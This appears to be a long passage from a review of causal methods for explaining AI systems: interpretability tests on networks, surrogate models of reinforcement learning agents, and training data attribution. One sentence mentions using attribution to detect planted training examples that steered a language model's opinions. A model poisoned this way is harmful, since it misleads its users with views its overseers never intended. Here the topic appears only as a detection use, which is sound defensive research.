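Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this share as a measure of how well the algorithm approximates the network. The advantage of swapping over zeroing is that the pasted values are ones the network produces for some input.

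Trained networks are seldom as tidy as this one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, no group of neurons corresponded to B₁. They found the variable only after a rotation, which replaces the neurons with new coordinates, each a weighted mixture of the neurons. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the rotation until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how the language model Llama does addition.

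Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm, whereas sparse autoencoders, like the autoencoders of Harradon and colleagues, start from the network's activity. Sparse autoencoders learn a code in which few features are active at once. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes their goal, too, as finding a causal abstraction of the network.

### Many explanations of one network

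A network that passes the swapping test for one algorithm might also pass it for others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

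In the network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and checked where in the network each might be running. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

These explanations conflict. One algorithm computes XOR by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another checks whether only the left input is on or only the right. An engineer could use the first to predict what would happen if the "both on" step failed, but not the second, which has no such step.

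When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

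All of these networks are tiny compared with a working image detector, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. This is often a fair standard for an operational user. All 85 circuits give the same output for each input the network was built for, so they give the same prediction about the effect of changing an input. The differences between them matter more to an engineer who wants to repair a step inside the network, or to anyone who relies on the supposed algorithm to predict behaviour on new kinds of input.

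### Mappings that fit anything

A different objection concerns the map between network and algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any network that solves a task will match any algorithm for that task. Their main further assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm. They consider these assumptions reasonable in practice but acknowledge that some fail in certain settings.

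Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not. In one experiment, a language model was given a sentence about one person giving something to another and had to complete it with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Because these models had not learned the task, the right answers must have come from the map. With linear maps, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. That fits the common assumption that networks store concepts as directions in their activity, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this evidence.

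One result suggests a solution to this problem. A map fitted on some names passed ordinary tests on unseen sentences, but its accuracy was low when the names were also new.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of difference. They accept that, without limits on the map, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone could in principle use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much. People want explanations so they can predict what a system will do in new cases or after further training. If a child who has learned with shapes and faces really compares the two pairs as the algorithm does, the child should also succeed with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate causal variables and could then predict how a language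 model would handle variants of a task.

This reply seems right about what explanations are for, but researchers still have to find out which maps are contrived. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps isn't enough. A simplified version of their argument uses two numbers, d and s, in one layer of a language model. Let d be +1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and −1 if it is a woman, and suppose that no later layer uses d. Let s determine the verb, with "is" for positive values and "are" for negative ones, and let s be 0.5 for every singular subject.

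A linear map can replace d and s with d + s and d − s. For a man, these are 1.5 and 0.5, and for a woman, d + s is −0.5. If we paste the woman's value of d + s into the man's sentence and keep his d − s, solving for d and s gives d = 0 and s = −0.5, so the verb becomes "are". The swap makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although nothing in the model connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call such a false link a parasite feature, and they found this one in a real language model, Pythia-1b.

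Sutter and colleagues' other case is more plausible than that rule, and researchers had seriously proposed it. To add 27 and 64, a model might have an internal variable for carrying the one. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations alone don't find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map does, and its swaps are highly accurate on held-out sums. Yet when they removed the two dimensions involved from the model's activity, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is strong evidence that the model hardly needs those dimensions to add, even though changing them can change its answer. It isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

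Makelov and colleagues had already warned of such false links in 2024, noting that a swap can work through a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. By 2026, caution about the swapping test had become common. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a new way to locate variables, notes that high accuracy supports a match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) still regards intervention tests as the strongest available, but lists practical limits in complex systems that involve chance. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to find the simple model without anyone proposing it first, and gives theorems on when the result is unique.

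*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a researcher who reports that a pedestrian detector relies on a "head" variable because swapping it changes the output is assuming, among other things, that no other part of the network carries the same information and that the swap didn't activate a normally idle pathway. The experiments above suggest ways to check such a report. Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the detector, where it should fail, remove the variable to see whether detection suffers, and try the swap on kinds of images not used to find the variable.

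## How can an agent's behaviour be modelled causally from outside?

Operational users rarely have access to an agent's network, and the swapping experiments on language models show how easily even researchers can misread one. An analyst can instead treat the agent as a black box and fit a separate model, called a surrogate causal model, to its behaviour. The surrogate only has to correctly predict what would have happened if something the user can name had been different, and it isn't meant to copy the agent's internal computation.

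*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that train a readable surrogate model to imitate an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. Other works in the survey build a readable model of the environment in which the agent acts. Users need to know which kind they have. The small-unit leader can use a model of the policy to learn what makes the vehicle turn back, but can use a model of the environment only to learn what happens when it does.

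### Experimenting on an agent in a simulator

Watching an agent is often not enough to find out what it responds to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) shows this with two agents in a T-shaped maze, which has a reward pill at either the left or the right end. In ordinary runs, the floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. Agent A had trained only in mazes like these, and agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill. Both looked competent, each going left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

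The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. They averaged over the two types of floor to find the effect of placing the pill on the left, as with day and night in the camera example. Agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but for agent A the probability was 0.536, close to chance. When the researchers set the floor instead, agent A's choice followed it about 99% of the time and agent B's about half the time, which showed that agent A had learned to respond to the floor and not the pill.

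The camera's logs contained all four combinations of light and head, but ordinary runs in the maze never combine a grass floor with a pill on the left. To see how the agent responds to that combination, an analyst has to create it.

An analyst can also use a simulator to answer questions about a single case. Déletang and colleagues fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its chance events. The analyst can rewind a run, change one thing, and let it continue with the same chance events. For the pedestrian that the camera system missed, the data gave only a range of probabilities, whereas a rerun with the same seed would give a yes or no.

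CAMEL also used experiments, but its team wanted to express the results in terms users know. A user may ask whether brighter clothing would have helped a vision system detect a pedestrian it missed, but the system's inputs are pixels. Druce and colleagues therefore learned a separate causal model. Its treatments, the variables whose effects they wanted to know, describe what the agent perceives, and its outcomes are the agent's actions. To get data, they changed one aspect of the game at a time and recorded how the agent responded.

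In the team's StarCraft task, a user picks one of the agent's actions from a replay, and the model shows what led to it. For example, the agent attacked a location because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the marines. The user can also query which changes would have led to a different action. This requires the team to choose variables that capture what the agent responds to, and the agent to respond to them consistently, which the team's earlier Amidar agent did not do.

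Druce and colleagues give no figure for the model's fidelity. Their agents would have suited a test of it, because the team had deliberately given them failures with known causes. One agent, for example, stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the number of marines was odd. This rule is hard to recover because, with such an enemy present, each additional marine switches the failure on or off. A straight line fitted to the cases from 1 to 10 marines has a slope of only −0.03, so an analyst who used one would tell users that the number of marines hardly matters.

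### Modelling what the agent's actions lead to

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an agent's action by its consequences. Their action influence model consists of variables, actions and equations, with a separate equation for each action that can influence a variable. For example, the equation

S = F(W), when the action is "build a supply depot"

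gives the number of supply depots S from the number of workers W, and applies only when the agent builds a depot.

The researchers draw the arrows by hand, deciding which variables influence which and through which action. During training, the agent stores each observation, the action it took, and the next observation. A regression then fits each equation to the stored steps in which the agent took the relevant action. Madumal and colleagues accept that the results are only approximate, but argue that drawing the arrows is much easier than learning a full model of the game, and that the arrows can be tested against data.

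Their main example comes from a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds another supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The method works out an answer as follows:

1. It follows the arrows from the chosen action to the goal. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.
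2. It does the same for the rejected action. More barracks also lead to more units, and so to the same goal.
3. It works out a situation in which the agent would have built barracks. Everything is as before, except that there are 3 supply depots.
4. It keeps only what differs between the two situations, which is 1 depot against 3, and adds the goal.

A template turns this into the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the numbers, although a player would find "it would have built barracks if it had three depots" more useful.

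It is not clear where the 3 comes from. Madumal and colleagues define the alternative situation by keeping the variables that lead to the rejected action at their current values and simulating its consequences. But the consequences they list for building barracks don't include the number of depots. They say only that the explanation needs the "optimal" value of S. A user would want to know whether the agent really builds barracks when it has three depots, and could find out by putting it in that situation.

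A more basic limitation is that the method's equations describe how the game responds to actions, not what makes the agent choose them. Suppose someone trained a second agent to build a depot whenever it had an odd number of marines. Depots would have the same consequences in the game, so the method could give the same sensible reason for the second agent's depots without telling the user that the choice depended on the number of marines.

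To predict an agent's next action from the consequences of its possible actions, Madumal and colleagues assume that the agent tries to follow the best policy. They use each equation to calculate a variable's next value, compare this with the variable's actual value, and pick the action associated with the largest difference. If building a depot would raise the number of depots from 1 to 2, and training soldiers would raise the number of units from 22 to 26, they predict that the agent will train soldiers. The published steps compare these differences directly, although a depot and a soldier are not equivalent.

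This rule predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft. The best results elsewhere were 86.0% for CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 69.7% to 74.2% for three other standard tasks, and 56.9% for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot's actions are continuous amounts, which the method can't handle accurately. Madumal and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the agent's most common action, so it is hard to say how impressive the 94.7% is.

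Assuming that an agent is nearly optimal is reasonable when explaining good play to a spectator. It works poorly for the small-unit leader, who needs to know when the vehicle makes mistakes, because the assumption is false in those cases.

### Simulating what else could have happened

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed causal graph doesn't suit road traffic, because the graph could become unmanageably large with so many vehicles influencing each other, and it might need frequent recalculation as the situation changed. Their method, CEMA, instead requires a forward model, a program that generates possible continuations of the current traffic.

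In CEMA's main example, a car cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle and slows down. The autonomous vehicle changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. To answer, CEMA rewinds to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 futures. The vehicle changes lanes in some and stays in its lane in others, and CEMA compares the two groups in two ways.

One comparison covers the vehicle's goals, such as reaching its destination quickly and avoiding collisions. If, hypothetically, the vehicle takes 12 seconds on average in the futures where it changes lanes and 17 seconds in the others, changing lanes saves 5 seconds. In the actual example, travel time showed the largest difference, so the passenger learns that the vehicle changed lanes to arrive sooner.

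The other comparison covers what the other vehicles do. CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple formula for the probability of a yes-or-no result, to predict from their behaviour whether the autonomous vehicle changes lanes. It then ranks features such as "decelerates" and "slower than us" by their weights. If the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, CEMA answers that the other car is slower and decelerating. CEMA thus covers both "what for?" and "how come?", the two meanings of "why" that Dennett distinguishes.

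Gyevnar and colleagues say they avoid using a surrogate model. This is largely true for the autonomous vehicle, because its own planning software chooses its actions in the simulations. But the logistic regression is still a small model fitted to the vehicle's behaviour, and the forward model has to predict what everyone else on the road will do. If the forward model gives a left turn by another car a probability near zero, the simulations will hardly ever include one and will reveal little about how the vehicle would respond. The researchers therefore add a constant to each probability and rescale, which makes the simulated traffic a little less realistic but covers more possibilities. With their constant of 0.1, three possible destinations with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would get about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08.

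Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four traffic scenarios, and the causes it found agreed with explanations that experts had already published. It found the same main causes in a busier version of the lane-change scenario, with 20 vehicles and 180 features. Its ranking of causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions about other drivers. These results are encouraging, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, and Gyevnar and colleagues don't report how often CEMA correctly predicts what the vehicle would do after a specific change.

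That test would be useful because CEMA ranks the other vehicles' behaviour by how well it correlates with the lane change across the simulations. One feature is whether the other car is slower than the autonomous vehicle, which CEMA measures partly after the lane change has begun. A vehicle that has moved into a free lane and accelerated will be faster than the car it left behind, so "slower than us" may be partly an effect of the lane change it is meant to explain. Features that nearly always occur together are also hard to separate. If the other car brakes only in the futures where it turns right, we can't tell from the simulations whether the vehicle responds to the braking or to the turn, unless someone makes the car brake without turning.

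### Estimating effects from recorded games

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that action influence models tell viewers little about games with many units. Attacking units can only attack, so an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" appears whenever they are destroying the base, which anyone watching can see. CausalXRL therefore leaves actions off its arrows, which connect variables that experts have chosen, such as the number of each type of unit on each side.

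The method works out the arrows from recorded play, so nobody has to draw them. For every ordered pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in one from the current value of the other and of all the remaining variables. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, each of which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions and gives a number for each group. The effect of one variable on the other is

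effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where f is the fitted model and x stands for the remaining variables. The values 1 and 0 are on a standardised scale, so for a count of units, 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The method draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are on the same side of zero. It can do this for whole games, to display a general strategy, or for a single moment.

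Zhang and colleagues demonstrate CausalXRL on MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which barracks produce Light, Heavy and Ranged units. At one point in a game, the arrows in the causal graph indicated that more blue barracks would lead to more blue Ranged units, which would lead to fewer red Heavy units. A few steps later, a newly built Ranged unit destroyed a Heavy one. The graph shows how the two armies affect each other in games that this agent plays. Its arrows combine the effects of the agent's choices, the game's rules and the opponent's habits, so a user can't rely on them when the opponent changes.

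CausalXRL learns from recordings, so it depends on having no unmeasured confounders. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. The records will associate the treatment with bad outcomes even if it helps, because they don't include what the doctors sensed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that copying someone's decisions can fail if the copier can't see what that person saw.

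An analyst studying an agent has an advantage over one studying doctors, because everything that can influence the agent's choice is in its input, memory or random seed, and the analyst can in principle record all three. Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they say that their variables include all the relevant ones. This is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the agent sees where every unit is, while the graph includes only how many there are. If enemies close to the base lead the agent to build Heavy units and also kill its workers, the graph may wrongly show Heavy units reducing the number of workers. Zhang and colleagues did include elapsed time, because two counts can rise together over a game without affecting each other.

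They also warn that the graphs are surrogates of the policy's behaviour and are not meant to recover its "internal reasoning or neural computations".

Even people who know such games well can find the graphs confusing. In one example, blue Ranged units reduced the number of blue Heavy units with a strength of −0.88, and Heavy units reduced Ranged ones with a strength of −0.55. One of the eight experienced players who tried the system couldn't make sense of this loop until an experimenter explained it. The player then understood that the agent was choosing between two ways of spending its resources. In the graph for whole games, both of the loop's arrows disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. A user who sees only the standard graph can't tell which arrows would pass the stricter test.

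### Accurate predictions from the wrong causes

Zhang and colleagues tested fidelity by predicting the agent's actions, and compared CausalXRL with a linear model and a decision tree that had no causal graph. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
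| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in three of the four environments, but an ordinary decision tree beat it on CartPole. These figures are weaker evidence about the causal graphs than they appear to be. The test included only cases in which the graph gave the action at least one cause, so it left out those in which a user would get no explanation. The method also predicted actions using variables that the graph did not identify as causes, so some of its accuracy may come from information that a user following the explanation would ignore. Finally, the models in the test included the agent's actions as variables, unlike the graphs of unit counts that Zhang and colleagues showed to players.

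A model can predict recorded behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong causes. In the maze, a surrogate that predicts agent A's choice from the pill's location would be right about 99% of the time in ordinary runs, but only about half the time once someone moved the pill.

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. A surrogate fitted to an agent's logs is also an imitator, with the agent as its expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the expert's recorded braking well, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. On the road, the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian,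 because the light stays off until the network brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same case as hidden confounding, in which the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments that also show this problem. In a realistic video game, one network saw the car's recent path and another did not. The network that saw the path was better at predicting the expert's actions in data it hadn't trained on, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had almost twice as many collisions. A team choosing between the two by predictive accuracy alone would have picked the worse driver.

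de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can only answer questions about interventions correctly if it has the correct causal graph. Finding that graph is hard because there are so many candidates. With the 14 variables of MicroRTS-Lite, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sets of causes for an action, and many of them may fit the recordings about equally well. de Haan and colleagues narrow the candidates down by intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations or by letting the candidate policies act and comparing their rewards.

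A surrogate can also be fitted directly to the results of interventions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to an agent's actions, observe how the total reward changes, and learn a simplified causal model that responds to interventions approximately as the full system does. They prove that, for one class of models, exactly one solution matches the full system perfectly. They used the method to find biases and failures in policies for tasks including robot table tennis. The method explains why a policy succeeds or fails, which is closer to the small-unit leader's question than why it took one particular action.

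### What a simulator leaves out

Under favourable conditions, experiments can recover a complete model. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) describes an algorithm that queries an agent about chosen situations to learn the preconditions and effects of its actions. The paper proves that the learned model is sound and complete, meaning that it contains nothing false about the agent's actions and leaves nothing out. But the proof assumes that a true model of preconditions and effects exists, which may not be the case for a deep network that controls a vehicle.

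An analyst also has to think of the right experiment. Moving the pill showed that agent A wasn't following it, but Déletang and colleagues point out that finding what an agent follows instead can be much harder. In their maze, the floor was an obvious candidate, but an agent driving through a town could be responding to shadows, road markings, the time since its last turn, or some combination of these. Their examples are tiny grid worlds. They expect the methods to carry over to complex environments but describe the work as labour-intensive.

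Some experiments also put the agent in situations that it would never meet. An experiment can show how the agent responds to an enemy that appears from nowhere, but that response may not matter on a mission. Analysts can reduce this problem by making only changes that could occur naturally, but then they cannot separate some causes from each other.

Above all, experiments in a simulator can vary only the factors its builders included. Suppose again that cold disables the small-unit leader's vehicle, and that the simulator has day and night but no temperature. The simulated vehicle will complete its night patrols, and a causal model fitted to those runs will correctly show that darkness has no effect. Relying on that model, the leader will then send the vehicle out on a freezing night, and the cold will disable it.

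## How can the way a system was trained explain what it does?

Experiments in a simulator change the situation but not the trained agent. They can show that agent A followed the floor in the maze, but not how it came to do so. To answer that causal question about training, we need to know what the system would do now if the data, the reward or the practice environment had been different. In the maze example, we can compare agent A with agent B, which trained in more varied mazes and learned to follow the pill.

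### Training again

The direct way to test whether part of the training causes a behavior is to change only that part, train again and compare the results. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, did this with a cheap robot arm that was trained to put a green ball in a basket by imitating recordings of a person steering it. With one learning method, Diffusion Policy, the arm hardly ever started moving. Each recording began with an idle stretch, typically about three seconds, before the person started steering. Cowling cut this stretch from every recording and trained again with the same settings, and the arm no longer failed to start. The idle stretch was therefore a cause of the failure to start, although the retrained arm still completed the task only about half the time at best.

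Retraining a system once is often inconclusive because training involves chance. The random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different systems. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that when researchers ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five, the two groups' averages could look like the results of different algorithms.

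Suppose the small-unit leader's vehicle completes 45% of its night tasks, and 55% after its makers retrain it with more night patrols, and that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a rise of 10 points or more would happen by chance about one time in four. With ten runs on each set of data, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and chance would produce such a rise only about 1% of the time. Cowling tested ten models trained on the original recordings and ten trained on the shortened ones, which is enough to detect a difference as large as that between an arm that stays still and one that moves.

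A single trained agent's score can also vary each time it plays the same game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with ten seeds on each of five Atari games and had every agent play 100 times. With one algorithm on the game Q*bert, the scores fell into two clusters, and scores near the average of about 2,425 were among the rarest. After retraining, an agent could score in the lower cluster more often but get higher scores in the upper one, leaving its average unchanged. Comparing averages would miss this change.

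### Estimating the effect of a training example

Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would differ had certain training examples been left out or changed. In the simplest version, leave-one-out, the influence of an example z on a measurement m is

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

where D is the training data and θ(D) stands for the weights that training produces from it. The measurement might be the error on one image. Computing this for a million examples would take a million retrainings.

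Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining, by working out what would happen if an example counted slightly less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the case the user asks about, and L is the loss, or error. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying H⁻¹ by ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the weights would move if z counted less, and multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) gives a score for the change in the loss on z′. A positive score means that the loss on z′ would rise without z, so z helped. Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing z completely.

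Suppose a program predicts a convoy's travel time by averaging its training journeys, which took 20, 40 and 120 minutes. It predicts 60 minutes, and retraining it without the 120-minute journey gives 30. The influence function estimates the shift as (60 − 120)/3 = −20, which gives 40. This estimate is wrong because it takes the effect of slightly reducing the journey's weight and extends it in a straight line to complete removal. With N journeys, the estimated shift is (N − 1)/N of the true shift, so with 1,000 journeys the error would be 0.1% of the true shift.

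The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but engineers usually stop earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian of a network with a million weights also has a trillion entries. Practical methods therefore simplify the Hessian or, like GradSim, leave it out.

Another approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and work out each example's effect from the results. This is accurate, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) says it typically takes tens of thousands of retrainings. Researchers use fewer retrainings to check the methods that need less computation. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they add up the scores a method gives the examples in each subset to predict the result of training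 on that subset, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. A correlation of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the right order. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) recommends this check as a practical substitute for thousands of leave-one-out runs.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does much better by this measure than earlier methods. It calculates the influence function exactly, by tracing the effect of each example's weight through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data and retrained it. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

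*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the calculation takes about as much computing as the training itself for each output that someone asks about, though the result then covers every possible subset of the training data. The result is still a straight-line estimate, so good predictions for removing a random 1% of the data don't guarantee good ones for a larger change. A leader is more likely to ask about the larger change, such as removing all the night patrols.

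### One model or many

Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions also concern a particular kind of counterfactual. Let f(w) be a model's output after training on data with weights w, and f̂(w) a method's prediction of it. The expected squared error over random seeds has two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

A better method can reduce the error in predicting the average model, but not the spread of models around that average, which comes from the random seed, not the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this spread by fixing the seed, so they predict how a specific model would have turned out with different data. Déletang and colleagues fixed the seed of a simulated run for the same reason. This kind of prediction suits someone investigating a vehicle already in service, but a unit that asks the manufacturer for a new version with more night training needs to know the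 range of vehicles it might get.

Removing a training example can change how much a model's results vary between retraining runs, even when the average result stays the same. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found an example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, compare two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Each removal raises accuracy by 0.1 points on average, but someone who will retrain only once can rely on a gain only from the first.

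Panda and colleagues also show how unstable ordinary influence scores can be. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images of the same class. One of the images scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. They propose measuring an example's influence by how easily one could distinguish the results of training with it from the results of training without it, given the usual variation between runs.

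Leave-one-out also works poorly when training examples are similar. If a vehicle learns to stop at bridges from fifty similar recordings, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though together they cause the behaviour. An engineer has to remove the whole group to find the cause.

### How well attribution works on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples identified as influential for a model's behaviour are related to that behaviour. They trained small language models on a full set of texts, and on the same set without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For behaviour that the model learned only from the full set, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential.

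The results varied widely between behaviours. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, although an ordinary word search found such examples perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. With models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

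A sentence about Paris alone may still have influenced the answer, so low figures don't prove the scores wrong. But a user who assumes the list shows the system's sources will often be misled. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and models far smaller than those in common use. They cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, which found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

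Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that such failures can happen when a fact appears in many training documents. They taught invented facts to a language model with four billion weights, so they knew which documents the facts came from. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When each appeared in fifty, TRAK found less than 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a more robust method, fell from 70% to 45%.

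The trouble is that only a few words in a document state the fact, and standard methods average over all of them. The usual training loss also gives little weight to words the model predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives the correct word,

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

so a word predicted with p = 0.99 keeps only a hundredth of its weight. After training, the words that state a learned fact are often among these. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document. In one test, this raised a simple method's success from 1% to 100%.

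They also checked the new loss by retraining, on a separate set of facts, with eight seeds. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with the new one. Retraining gives better evidence than finding the right documents because it tests the causal claim directly. Even so, Yu and colleagues advise caution with existing methods in real-world settings.

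### What a user could do with the answer

An operational user has little use for a ranked list of documents, but attribution can still guide what the user asks for. *GUILD* (2026) uses exact attribution scores to guide the collection of further demonstrations for robots. The scores estimate how giving each recorded demonstration more or less weight would affect the robot's performance where it will work. A unit could use such scores to decide whether to record more night patrols or more muddy tracks. Attribution may also help to detect tampering. Panda and colleagues used their method to find planted examples that steered the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. An analyst who suspects such interference could ask for a similar check.

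People deciding whether to rely on a system today would probably find a plain account of its training conditions more useful than scores for single examples. For reinforcement learning, such an account is also easier to provide than the scores. The attribution methods above assume a fixed set of examples, but an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data as it goes. Changing its reward or practice environment changes what it does, and so what it experiences afterwards. The CAMEL team's Amidar agent shows how much an account of training conditions can explain.

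### The agent that seemed to dodge

In the video game Amidar, the player earns points by covering the line segments of a maze and dies if touched by one of five enemies. The CAMEL team trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, until it regularly finished most or all of the first level. The DQN appeared to dodge enemies, for example by moving towards one and turning into a side street at the last moment.

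Druce and colleagues wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on", but they recall in their retrospective that they couldn't get sensible ones. When they changed the situation, the agent didn't react consistently. They spent a long time looking for errors in their explanation software before they suspected the agent. They then tested it in games with fewer enemies or none, with parts of the board already marked as visited, or with the player in a different place, and the score collapsed each time.

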